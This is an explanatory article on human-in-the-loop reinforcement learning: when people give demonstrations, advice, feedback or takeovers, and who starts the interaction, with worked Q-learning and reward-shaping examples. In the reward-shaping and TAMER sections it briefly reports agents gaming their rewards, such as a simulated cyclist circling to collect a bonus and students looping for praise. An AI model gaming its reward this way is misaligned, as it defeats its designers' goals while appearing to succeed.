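# Human-in-the-loop interactive reinforcement learning: when the human takes part and who starts the interaction

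## How a person can take part in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to choose the actions that earn more. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, also called interactive reinforcement learning, a person helps by showing the program how to do the task, suggesting what to do next, judging what it has just done, or taking the controls for a while. Researchers often call the learning program the student and its helper the teacher. The student may be a game-playing program, a robot or a language model. The teacher is normally a person, but much of the research uses a second program instead, because a program is available at any hour and costs almost nothing.

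People want to help mainly because learning alone is slow. A student without help begins by acting at random. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) mention OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2, which trained on 180 years of simulated play per day. In their own simulated soccer game, three minutes of human guidance saved a student seven hours of learning. This is one favourable case in a simulator, and the ratio may not hold for other tasks.

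### States, actions and Q-values

At each step, a delivery robot in an office building observes a state (where it is and how much charge it has left), chooses an action (forward, left or right) and receives a reward, perhaps 10 for a delivery and −1 for every step on the way. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual mathematical description of such a task, a Markov decision process, consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

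The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The student tries to maximise

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies ten steps further off adds only about 3.5 to the sum. With γ = 0.999 it adds 9.9, so the student will go a long way for it.

Many students learn a policy through Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward the student will collect if it takes action a in state s and continues from there. If the Q-values are accurate, the student can simply choose the action with the highest one. Early in training they are inaccurate, so the student must sometimes try other actions. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the student takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε.

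### Two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for improving Q-values from experience. Both start from the same event: the student was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Q-learning then changes the old estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. Sarsa has the same formula without the maximum:

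Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the student actually selects in s′, even if it chooses at random. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the robot drives forward along a corridor, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a junction. Its Q-value for driving forward was 2. At the junction its Q-value for left is 4 and for right is 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Q-learning assumes that the robot will take the best-looking action next, which is left:

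2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2) = 3.3

Now suppose the robot, exploring, turns right. Sarsa uses that choice:

2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 1 − 2) = 1.95

Had the robot turned left, Sarsa would also have arrived at 3.3. The two rules differ only in the next action they assume.

This difference affects what a student learns from a teacher's advice. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) trained students with both kinds of algorithm. They treat a teacher's suggestion as "a particularly lucky form of exploration", so the student takes the suggested action and updates its Q-values as if it had chosen the action itself. If a teacher says "left" just as the robot is about to turn right, a Sarsa student records 3.3 for the corridor instead of 1.95, so its estimate includes the effect of the teacher's help. A Q-learning student records 3.3 with or without the advice. The distortion need not last,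 since the student keeps learning after the teacher leaves, and Taylor and colleagues point out that advice cannot change which policy is optimal as long as it eventually stops.

Torrey and Taylor found that students benefit much more from advice when the starting Q-values are low, and used low values throughout. If the starting values are all very high, trying an action usually lowers its value, so the student turns to actions it hasn't tried and puts off repeating the one the teacher recommended. If the starting values are low, good advice raises the value of the recommended action above the alternatives, and the student soon repeats it.

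A table with one Q-value per state and action works only for small tasks. In the version of Pac-Man that Torrey and Taylor used, the maze has 1,293 locations, and a full state also includes the position of every ghost and every remaining pellet. The student agents described each possible move by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest food pellet after making it, and learned a weight for each feature. Neural networks can estimate Q-values in larger tasks. Some methods don't use Q-values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and actor-critic methods learn a policy and an estimate of how good each state is. A scheme that decides when to help by comparing Q-values therefore works only if the student or the teacher has them.

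### What the person can supply

If a robot at a junction is about to turn right when left is better, a person can respond in several ways, each giving the robot different information.

In a demonstration, the person drives the whole route, and the student receives a record of states, each paired with the action a competent driver took there. The record doesn't show how much worse other actions would have been, and it includes few of the situations that a competent driver avoids. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) separate demonstration from every kind of advice because a teacher must carry out the task to demonstrate it but only needs to communicate to give advice.

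In action advice, the teacher recommends one action for one state, such as "turn left", and the environment still supplies the reward. The teacher and student need to share only the set of actions. They can perceive the world differently and learn by different algorithms, which is partly why Torrey and Taylor chose this form. Guidance is a looser variant in which the person narrows the options or points to an object worth going to. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that pointing to an object requires the student to already be able to work out which actions lead there, so it needs a model of its surroundings.

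With evaluative feedback, the person waits for the student to turn right and then presses a button for −1. The student learns that its action was poor. At a junction with two exits it can infer which action would have been better, but a robot arm with hundreds of possible movements can infer almost nothing about this. Evaluative feedback is attractive because the teacher only has to recognise whether the task is done well or badly, not know how to do it. However, a button press always arrives late and may refer to the last action or to the whole approach to the junction, so the student has to guess which behaviour earned it. People are also inconsistent judges. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people tend to stop pressing once the student has learned the task, and that binary judgements have worked better as information about the policy than as rewards to be added up. They also describe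 a comparison by Krening and Feigh in which people who gave action advice trained the student faster and had a better experience than people who gave evaluative feedback.

*CueLearner* (2025) uses an intermediate form called relative feedback, in which the teacher picks from a short menu to show how the action should have differed, for instance further to the left. The teacher still doesn't need to know the best action, and the student learns which way to adjust the action as well as whether it was good.

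A person can express a preference by comparing two stretches of the agent's behaviour and choosing the better one. The agent learns which is better, but not by how much or whether either is good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, collects many such comparisons, fits a reward model that predicts them, and then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. One comparison carries little information, so the speed of collecting them matters. In an expert evaluation, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) obtained 86.7% more preferences by letting people compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs. Comparisons are also of little use at the very start of training, when both behaviours are random.

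In a takeover, the person takes the joystick, turns the robot left and perhaps drives it a few more metres. This gives the student a short demonstration and a strong hint that it was doing something wrong. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) makes the hint explicit by treating each takeover as a preference for the human's action over the student's. This assumes that the human always knows and performs the best correction, but *OHP-RL* (2026) lists suboptimal interventions among the problems that research on real robots has come to recognise. A takeover also prevents the bad action, which a judgement made afterwards cannot do. In *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, Rosenstein and Barto used a conventional control program, running in parallel with the student, for both teaching and protection.

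The form that suits a task depends partly on what the person can do. Taylor and colleagues suggest that action advice may be most useful when there are many actions to choose from, and evaluative feedback when the teacher cannot make fast, low-level decisions and rewards from the environment are rare. They offer this as a conjecture because most researchers try to show that one method helps, and few examine where and why each form works best.

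Terms vary between the original papers, so it helps to check how each paper uses them. Najar and Chetouani collected cases in which "advice" covers judgements, instructions, constraints and even demonstrations, and in which "feedback" means either a judgement or a correction.

### When the person takes part

Besides the form of help, the designer has to decide when the person takes part and who starts each interaction. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists three possible times: before training, during training, and during deployment. It also divides a system's life into four phases, which do not exactly match these three times.

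| Phase | Who is chiefly involved | What people do | Time of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Machine learning specialist | Defines the states, actions and reward; may train the student on existing data | Before training |
| Learning | Domain expert, with specialists supervising | Gives demonstrations, advice, evaluative feedback or preferences | During training |
| Evaluation | Domain expert and specialists | Inspect the policy, test its limits, decide whether it is ready | None of the three |
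| Deployment | End-user | Sets the system's real-world goal and works with it | At deployment |

The mismatch in the evaluation row arises because the three times describe when a person helps the student learn, while an evaluator checks what it has learned. Evaluation still affects learning because the phases form a cycle. An expert who finds the policy unsafe can send the system back for more training or for a new definition of the problem. Evaluators may find it hard to judge a policy. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), researchers have paid far more attention to how students learn from people than to whether people can tell if their feedback helped.

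Demonstrations could go in either of the first two rows. Retzlaff and colleagues list them under the learning phase, but a person often records them before the student takes its first step. The phase is the kind of work going on, and the time is when the person produces the input. Contextual advice, meaning advice about a particular moment in the task, can also come at different times. Najar and Chetouani observe that a teacher can give it live or while reviewing a recording of what the student did earlier.

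Retzlaff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is fundamentally a human-in-the-loop method because somebody always defines the problem. In their running example of a robot finding its way through a forest, a reward function badly specified during development can impair even basic navigation. But if writing the reward function counts as being in the loop, every reinforcement learning system has a human in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes one system from another. A narrower definition, in which a person helps with the particular task beyond setting it up, is more useful for design.

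*Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* compares sequential training, in which the student learns first from the person and then from the environment's reward, with simultaneous training, in which it learns from both together. Simultaneous training lets the trainer step in whenever learning goes off course, but it is technically harder because the designer must decide how strongly to weigh the person's judgements against the reward at each point.

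### Who starts the interaction

An interaction is teacher-initiated if the teacher decides when to step in, and student-initiated if the student decides when to ask for help. Roboticists call these human-gated and robot-gated. In a jointly initiated interaction, the teacher and student share the decision. For example, the student may call for attention, and the teacher then decides whether advice is worth giving. Before training, the student isn't running and can't ask for anything, so the person decides what to provide. Once training has begun, all three arrangements are possible.

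Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of teaching a machine by telling it things to Alan Turing in 1950 and to John McCarthy's proposal for an "Advice Taker". An early version in reinforcement learning came from *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992), in which a human teacher could suggest an action for the student to take immediately. The idea of a student that asks for help goes back to *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996). Clouse's student asks when the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in its current state is small, because it then has little basis for preferring one action to another.

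In 2013, Torrey and Taylor applied the same subtraction to the Q-values of a fully trained teacher. They called the result state importance, since a large gap means that a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected return. Their teacher had an advice budget, a fixed number of times it could give advice, and tried to save it for important states. The teacher and student were both programs, but the budget was mainly for the student's sake, because Torrey and Taylor hoped that such teachers would one day instruct people, whose patience is limited.

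The teacher in that scheme watches every step until its budget runs out. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues argued that a human teacher could hardly be expected to do this. They proposed the joint form, in which the student asks for attention and the teacher decides whether to use some of its budget on advice. In their experiments, the teacher and student were again both programs.

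Classifications based only on whether the student waits for input or asks for it leave out this third possibility. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, for example, class the method of Amir and colleagues simply as active. Of the 22 systems they selected, they class 16 as passive, five as active and one as both, so the person held the initiative in most of this earlier work.

Who starts the interaction matters because the teacher and student have different information. The teacher understands the task and can see that a ghost is about to corner Pac-Man, or that the robot's next turn leads to a staircase, before the student has experienced the consequences. The student has access to its own estimates, which can show uncertainty that a teacher watching from outside cannot see. Neither source is fully reliable. The teacher may waste advice by telling the student to do what it was going to do anyway. The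 student's signs of uncertainty come from Q-values that are still wrong, and a small gap between those values may mean either that the student is uncertain which action is better or that the choice makes no difference. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was not yet clear when the student should ask for advice and when the teacher should volunteer it.

The timing of human input and the choice of who starts the interaction matter more because human attention is limited. With unlimited attention, the teacher could watch everything the agent did, the agent could query the teacher about everything, and the designer could discard any input that wasn't needed.

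### What help costs the person

Helping a student places three demands on a person. Giving advice or taking over is work. So is watching the student to see whether it needs help, even if the person never intervenes. A person who has to be available also cannot leave, even when the student needs no attention.

An advice budget limits only the first of these. Amir and colleagues therefore measured attention separately, using both the number of states the teacher had to look at and the length of the teaching period up to the last such look. They give two examples to show why both measures are needed. A person helping a self-driving car to improve is in the car anyway, so it hardly matters if the teaching goes on for months, but having to watch the road is a burden, and having to take the wheel is a greater one. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot has set the time aside and is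 already watching, so the aim is to shorten the session.

Two schedules can rank in opposite orders in these settings. Suppose one requires 100 pieces of advice and 5,000 looks within an hour, and the other requires 100 pieces of advice and 500 looks over eight hours. The driver would prefer the second schedule, and the visiting expert would prefer the first. The two would appear equal in a study that reports only the amount of advice.

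Designers can also build a cost for asking into the student's own objective. Vandenhof's *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* extends the Markov decision process so that the student can ask a teacher for advice at a cost, and has to learn when the advice is worth it. A cost per request accounts for the work of answering and, if set high enough, the interruption, but not the hours a teacher spends on call between requests.

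All of these measures count each look or answer as the same amount of effort, which suits a teacher that is a program, but people tire. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite several studies in which people gave less feedback and fewer positive responses as training went on, so an hour of a person's attention may help the student less late in a session than at the start.

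## What the human supplies before training

A person who prepares help before training can work at their own pace and discard bad attempts, because no agent is waiting for input or about to collide with something. They usually write the reward function and record some demonstrations, both of which affect how often someone has to step in later.

### Imitating the demonstrator first

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. It trains the student to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without using a reward. The student then behaves sensibly from its first step, but it copies the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill. If a small error takes it to a state the demonstrations don't cover, it has no example to copy and makes further errors. More demonstrations help, but they take time to record. In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), a cloned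 policy on a real robot arm put a peg in a hole 36% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 84% after 100. Recording the 100 demonstrations took about half an hour.

A student that will later learn from rewards also needs reasonable Q-values, and demonstrations alone don't provide them. Suppose every demonstrator turned left at a junction. Training on their data brings the Q-value for left to 2, but the value for right stays at whatever the untrained network produced, say 5. Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state, so it passes this meaningless 5 back to every corridor that leads to the junction.

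Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, deal with this by adding a penalty during a period of training on demonstrations alone:

max [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, the maximum runs over all actions a, and the margin l is zero for the demonstrator's action and positive for any other. With a margin of 1, the penalty at the junction is max(2, 5 + 1) − 2 = 4. The penalty reaches zero only when the value of left is at least 1 higher than the value of right. Training also uses the ordinary Q-learning updates, which keep the values of successive states consistent so that the student can keep learning once it starts to act.

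### Putting demonstrations in the replay buffer

Many algorithms store each step of experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly. A designer can add demonstrations to the same buffer. Q-learning can use them because its update depends on what followed an action, regardless of who chose it. An imperfect demonstration does less harm than in cloning, since the student can learn that a clumsy action led to a poor result. However, the recording must include the rewards, and the student has to experience or infer what better actions would have earned.

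Hester and colleagues used both methods. After the imitation phase, their student kept the demonstrations in the buffer permanently and sampled them more often than its own experience. In 41 of the 42 Atari games with human demonstrations, it scored better over the first million steps than a comparable student trained without them. The other student needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The student with demonstrations beat the best demonstration in 14 games.

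The imitation penalty may have held it back in some of the others. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* that a permanent penalty for departing from the demonstrator's actions can prevent the student from doing better than the demonstrator. They also trained a simulated robot arm with an imitation penalty, but added a Q-filter, which applies the penalty only in states where the student's own Q-values rate the demonstrator's action above the student's. With 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the arm learned to push a block in a quarter of the time it needed without them. It also learned to pick up a block, which it never did without demonstrations.

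In a task where the arm had to slide a puck to a target out of its reach, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The student could still use the other 93 because the algorithm also stored each attempt as if the target had been where the puck stopped.

The Q-filter relies on Q-values, which are least accurate early in training, when the student most needs the demonstrations. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every variant with the filter did worse than one that gradually reduced the weight of imitation, and early errors in the Q-values were one suggested cause. Methods that use rewards still tolerate bad data much better than plain copying does. In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), behaviour cloning failed on a drawer-opening task when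 random actions made up half of the data, but a method that combined cloning with Q-values learned a good policy. Ball, Smith and colleagues found in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) that standard replay algorithms, with a few changes, can use either a handful of expert demonstrations or many mediocre ones.

How a system uses demonstrations also affects how much supervision it needs later. Iavorskaia and colleagues cloned a policy from 20 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a second network to correct its actions while an operator stood by to take over. They compared this with HIL-SERL, which starts from the same 20 demonstrations but learns the whole policy under similar supervision. After ten minutes, their method succeeded in 64% of attempts at a hard peg insertion, against 30% for HIL-SERL, and on the peg tasks the operator generally had control for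 a smaller share of the time. On the easy peg task, their method reached 100% after eight minutes. If recording 20 demonstrations takes about six minutes, the total is 14 minutes of a person's time, which is less than half the time needed to record 100 demonstrations and produces a better policy.

The frozen policy doesn't explain the whole gain. Iavorskaia and colleagues also derived extra training signals from the takeovers. A version without those signals, but with the same frozen policy and the same kind of takeovers, ended at 24% on the easy task.

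### Rewards that guide without changing the goal

A delivery robot rewarded only for reaching the right door may wander for days before it receives a reward. A designer can add a bonus for each step in the right direction, but the bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, according to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

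Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the student moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take a corridor with three states: A, B and the goal C, where the attempt ends. Reaching C earns 10, every other step earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ(A) = −6, Φ(B) = −3 and Φ(C) = 0. The shaping rewards are then:

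- A to B: 0.9 × (−3) + 6 = 3.3
- B to C: 0.9 × 0 + 3 = 3
- B back to A: 0.9 × (−6) + 3 = −2.4

Unlike the naive bonus, potential-based shaping penalizes the student for stepping back. For three ways of behaving, the table gives the total discounted reward from A without a bonus, with a flat bonus of 3 for each step towards C, and with potential-based shaping.

| Behaviour | No bonus | Flat bonus of 3 | Potential-based shaping |
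|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to C | 9.0 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Turns back once at B, then drives to C | 7.3 | 14.9 | 13.3 |
| Drives between A and B for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 6.0 |

Under the flat bonus, the best policy is never to deliver anything. Potential-based shaping adds exactly 6 to every row, so the order stays the same. This happens because the potential of each state along the way enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the student arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two cancel. After n steps only the ends remain:

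γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has potential zero, or if the student continues forever and γⁿ shrinks to zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which here is 6 whatever the student does. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the true Q-value of every action in state s, so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task unless the designer knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that final states must have potential zero, a condition a designer can easily break when a program learns the potential.

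The theorem covers the best policy, not the time it takes to find it. Suppose falling down a staircase next to A ends the attempt with no task reward. The final state has potential zero, so the fall earns a shaping reward of 6, while the correct step to B earns 3.3. The fall is still much worse over a whole attempt (6 against 15), but a student that has not yet found C has no data showing this.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this effect in a small simulated maze with a strip of lava and one gap. They tested one potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal and another based on the shortest path around obstacles. Early in training, 23% of attempts without shaping ended in lava, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line one. The shortest-path potential still sped up learning,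 while the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. In a maze without lava, where the student could see less of its surroundings, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every run without shaping did. With a naive progress bonus, none of 20 runs learned. On a physical robot, somebody would have to take control to prevent each of those early failures, so a badly chosen potential can increase the need for supervision even though the theorem holds.

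Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping produces the same updates as starting the Q-values at the potential. Torrey and Taylor's students gained less from advice when their Q-values started high, so a potential set high everywhere could make a teacher's later advice less helpful.

Designers can also have a language model write the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such rewards need not have the potential-based form, and without it they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. If the student can collect a milestone bonus only once, it can't gain by looping back for more, but the bonus may still change which route is best. Rewards can also come from demonstrations. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) describes a method that corrects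 flawed demonstrations and then derives a potential from them. It matched or beat expert-written rewards on navigation tasks. Any errors left in the demonstrations can slow the student down, but they don't change the best policy if the shaping keeps its exact potential-based form.

### AutoSERL: one demonstration in place of an operator

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to move nearly all of the human's work to the time before training. They began by asking when the operators of HIL-SERL had needed to intervene, and identified three situations:

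- The student had settled on a poor solution, its movements had shrunk, and the arm kept hovering around one spot.
- Wrong Q-values kept sending the arm away from its target.
- The student was exploring normally, but an obstacle was in the way and the arm might hit it or get stuck.

They don't report how often each occurred. They also note that the arm could still jam close to the target when none of the three applied.

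The AutoSERL system handles these cases with rules built on a single recorded trajectory. On that trajectory, the person marks a safe position to retreat to and a later position where the held object is in stable contact with its target.

1. A window covering a stretch of the recorded trajectory slides forward by one point per time step. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead and not behind, a motion planner moves the arm to within 5 mm of it. Because the window keeps advancing, an arm that hovers or drifts away soon triggers a correction.
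2. If the arm has made almost no progress along the trajectory for 20 steps and is between the two marked points, the system moves it back to the safe position and replays the recorded movement up to the contact point.
3. Once the student completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system turns all of them off.

Liu and colleagues tested this on six tasks with two real robot arms. The table compares AutoSERL with HIL-SERL and with SERL, which is the same learning system without interventions. Both baselines started from 20 demonstrations.

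| Task | AutoSERL: minutes to 50 successes in 50 | SERL: successes in 50 after the same time | HIL-SERL: minutes to 50 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 0 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 6 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 0 | 70 |
| Pulling open a drawer | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The student learned to do the power-plug task in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99. Turning the interventions off mattered, because in the drawer task a student that kept receiving them improved for a while and then got worse. Using the sliding window without the recovery rule gave worse results than SERL, because the window could pull the arm into positions where it jammed.

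The human did more than give one demonstration. Someone also chose the two points, tuned the distances and judged by hand whether each attempt had succeeded. In the main comparison, every attempt began from the same arrangement, and all six tasks involve one held object and one target. Liu and colleagues varied the starting position only in the power-plug task, by up to 3 cm, and kept the interventions on throughout training for that task. They expect the recovery rule to fail in tasks that can go wrong in many ways, because a single trajectory shows only one way back.

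### Who takes the initiative

The teacher initiates nearly all of the help given before training, because there is no student yet to ask for it. The teacher therefore has to guess where the student will struggle. In AutoSERL, the person also decides in advance what should trigger an intervention, and a program applies the rule.

The exceptions involve a model that has already learned something. For example, a designer could train several copies of a robot policy on the first ten demonstrations and have each copy propose an action for a few hundred possible starting positions. Another demonstration will probably teach the policy more at positions where the copies disagree, so the program can request one there. Similarly, a pretrained language model can select the pairs of answers that a person should compare. In both cases the model selects the question, but the person decides when to run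 the selection and answers the question. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) extends the method of Hester and colleagues so that the student requests demonstrations, but the student makes these requests during training.

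## Advice and feedback the teacher chooses to give

Once training has begun, the teacher can see from the student's behaviour where it struggles, rather than having to guess. The teacher can recommend an action just before a difficult turn or press a button afterwards to judge how the student handled it, but choosing when to do so is difficult. In both cases the student keeps operating its own controls, unlike during a takeover.

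### Four rules for spending an advice budget

Torrey and Taylor wrote four rules for a teacher that has n pieces of advice to give. Under all of them, the teacher looks at each state the student reaches. If it has advice left and the rule's conditions hold, it recommends the action its own policy would choose, and its budget falls by one. The conditions are as follows:

1. Early advising has no further condition, so the teacher uses up its budget in the first n states.
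2. Importance advising requires the importance of the state, I(s), to reach a threshold t.
3. Mistake correcting requires the student to announce the action it is about to take. The teacher advises only if the state is important and the announced action differs from its own choice.
4. Predictive advising is mistake correcting without the announcement. After each episode, the teacher trains a classifier on the states it saw and the actions the student took there, and uses it to predict what the student will do next.

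With the teacher's Q-values, the importance of a state is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a teacher with a threshold of 200 watches a student pass through three states. In each one the student can go left, right or up.

| State | Teacher's Q-value for left | Right | Up | Importance | Importance advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 880 | 600 | 300 | Recommends left |
| B | 900 | 880 | 850 | 50 | Stays silent |
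| C | 900 | 880 | 600 | 300 | Recommends left |

In B, even the worst action loses only 50, so the teacher saves its advice. The teacher treats A and C the same, so it wastes advice in A if the student has already learned what to do there. Mistake correcting avoids this waste because the teacher gives no advice when the student announces the correct action in A, "left".

Mistake correcting can still waste advice on small errors. The teacher corrects a student that announces "right" in C, though the correction gains only 20, but lets a student that announces "up" in B lose 50. This is because I(s) measures the worst possible mistake in a state, whatever action the student announces. A teacher that knows the announced action could subtract its Q-value from that of the best action, and advise only when the difference is large.

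Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, objected that the range also ignores every action between the best and the worst. They tried the variance of the Q-values and their average distance from the mean as alternatives, but neither did significantly better in Pac-Man. All three measures give the same score to the values 900, 880, 600 and the values 900, 620, 600, although a student choosing at random makes a serious mistake a third of the time in the first case and two-thirds in the second.

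### Results in Pac-Man, Mountain Car and StarCraft

The Pac-Man teachers could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. A student learning alone needed 400 to 800 games, so the advice could cover only a tiny fraction of a student's training. Torrey and Taylor described the maze to each agent using either 16 simple features or 7 carefully engineered ones. Agents with the simple features learned to score about 2,600 points a game, and those with the engineered features learned to score about 3,800. Random play scored 250.

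The table shows results for teachers and students that all learned with a version of Sarsa. Torrey and Taylor compared the areas under the learning curves, averaged over at least 30 runs.

| Teacher's features | Student's features | Accuracy of the teacher's predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 79% | Every rule helped; mistake correcting and predictive advising did best, with no significant difference between them |
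| 7 | 7 | 86% | Mistake correcting did best, then predictive advising, then importance advising; early advising made no significant difference |
| 7 | 16 | 61% | Every rule helped, but predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising |
| 16 | 7 | 86% | Only mistake correcting and predictive advising helped |

Advice helped most when the teacher knew what the student was about to do. The teacher's predictions didn't have to be very accurate when the student was easy to help. At 79% accuracy, predictive advising matched mistake correcting for the 16-feature students, who gained from advice at almost any time. In the last row, the students eventually outperformed their teachers, so a teacher can be useful early on even if it will never play as well as the student.

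These results probably overstate the benefit of the three rules that use a threshold. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair and reported the best one, but a teacher with one student and a new task can't do that.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. Few individual moves decide the outcome, and teachers correctly predicted only 44% to 59% of the students' choices among three actions. With an advice budget of 100, mistake correcting and importance advising tended to have small advantages. Predictive advising did no better than early advising in three of the four pairings.

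Taylor and colleagues also tested the rules in a fight from StarCraft. A soldier with a gun has to shoot an enemy from behind a barrier, because it loses any fight at close range. They let the teacher give only 50 pieces of advice and added a rule that spaces the advice at regular intervals. With a good teacher, every rule beat learning alone, but only mistake correcting was significantly better than the rest.

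They then used a half-trained teacher, whose average reward was −10.7, compared with 16.2 for the good one. The rules ranked in roughly the same order, except that regularly spaced advice did much worse. This teacher's students learned to get the soldier killed quickly, because each further step brought a small penalty. After that, they had more trouble learning to win.

The best threshold was 24 for importance advising in StarCraft, 50 for the 16-feature pair in Pac-Man and 200 for the 7-feature pair. Q-values are in the units of each task's rewards, so a good threshold for one task can't simply be reused in another. In one Pac-Man test, when the threshold was raised from 100 to 250, the student learned little faster than it would have alone, because the teacher rarely found a state important enough to give advice. A threshold close to zero turns importance advising into early advising.

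### What the rules demand of a teacher

These rules would be hard for a person to follow, because the teacher has to keep watching until it has given all its advice, which takes longer when it saves advice for later. With 7-feature teachers and students, the best importance-advising teachers spread their 1,000 pieces of advice over 20 games, predictive advisers over 60 and mistake correctors over 100. A game can last 2,000 steps, so a teacher could have to watch up to 200,000 steps over 100 games, compared with 1,000 for early advising. The rule that makes the best use of advice may therefore require the most attention. Amir and colleagues later compared these rules with schemes in which the student asks for help.

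A person doesn't have Q-values either. Someone watching a delivery robot can see that a wrong turn near a staircase would be serious, but can't work out whether it would lower the robot's expected return by 300 or 150. They would have to use intuition instead of the threshold, and these experiments don't measure how well people would do that.

Even a program's Q-values can mislead. The 900 for going left in state A is the reward the teacher expects if it goes left and then follows its own policy. A beginner who goes left and then plays badly may earn much less, perhaps less than by going right. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) describes a human Pac-Man player who thinks only about surviving the next few seconds. A far-sighted teacher may direct this player into positions that are good only for someone who plans ahead.

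They found that a designer choosing a teacher should consider both its average score and how much its scores vary relative to that average. They also proposed an algorithm that uses the effect of advice on the student to learn when to give it. The algorithm can work without announcements from the student, which they considered unrealistic to expect from a human.

### TAMER: predicting the person's approval

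A teacher can give evaluative feedback without having Q-values or a threshold. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed *TAMER*, in which the student learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the teacher would give, by pressing a button, for action a in state s. The student takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It ignores any reward from the environment, so the teacher alone determines what it learns.

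The student doesn't add up future signals either, because Knox and Stone assume that the person has considered an action's long-term consequences before pressing the button. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that treating presses as rewards often leads students to repeat a cycle of behaviour that earns praise instead of doing what the trainer wanted.

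At each step, the TAMER student checks whether the person has pressed a button since the last step. If so, it compares the signal with its prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If not, it leaves the model unchanged, because the person may be satisfied, distracted or gone. It then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. Knox and Stone found that it often didn't need random exploration, because a bad action receives negative signals until its prediction drops below another action's, and the student then tries the other action.

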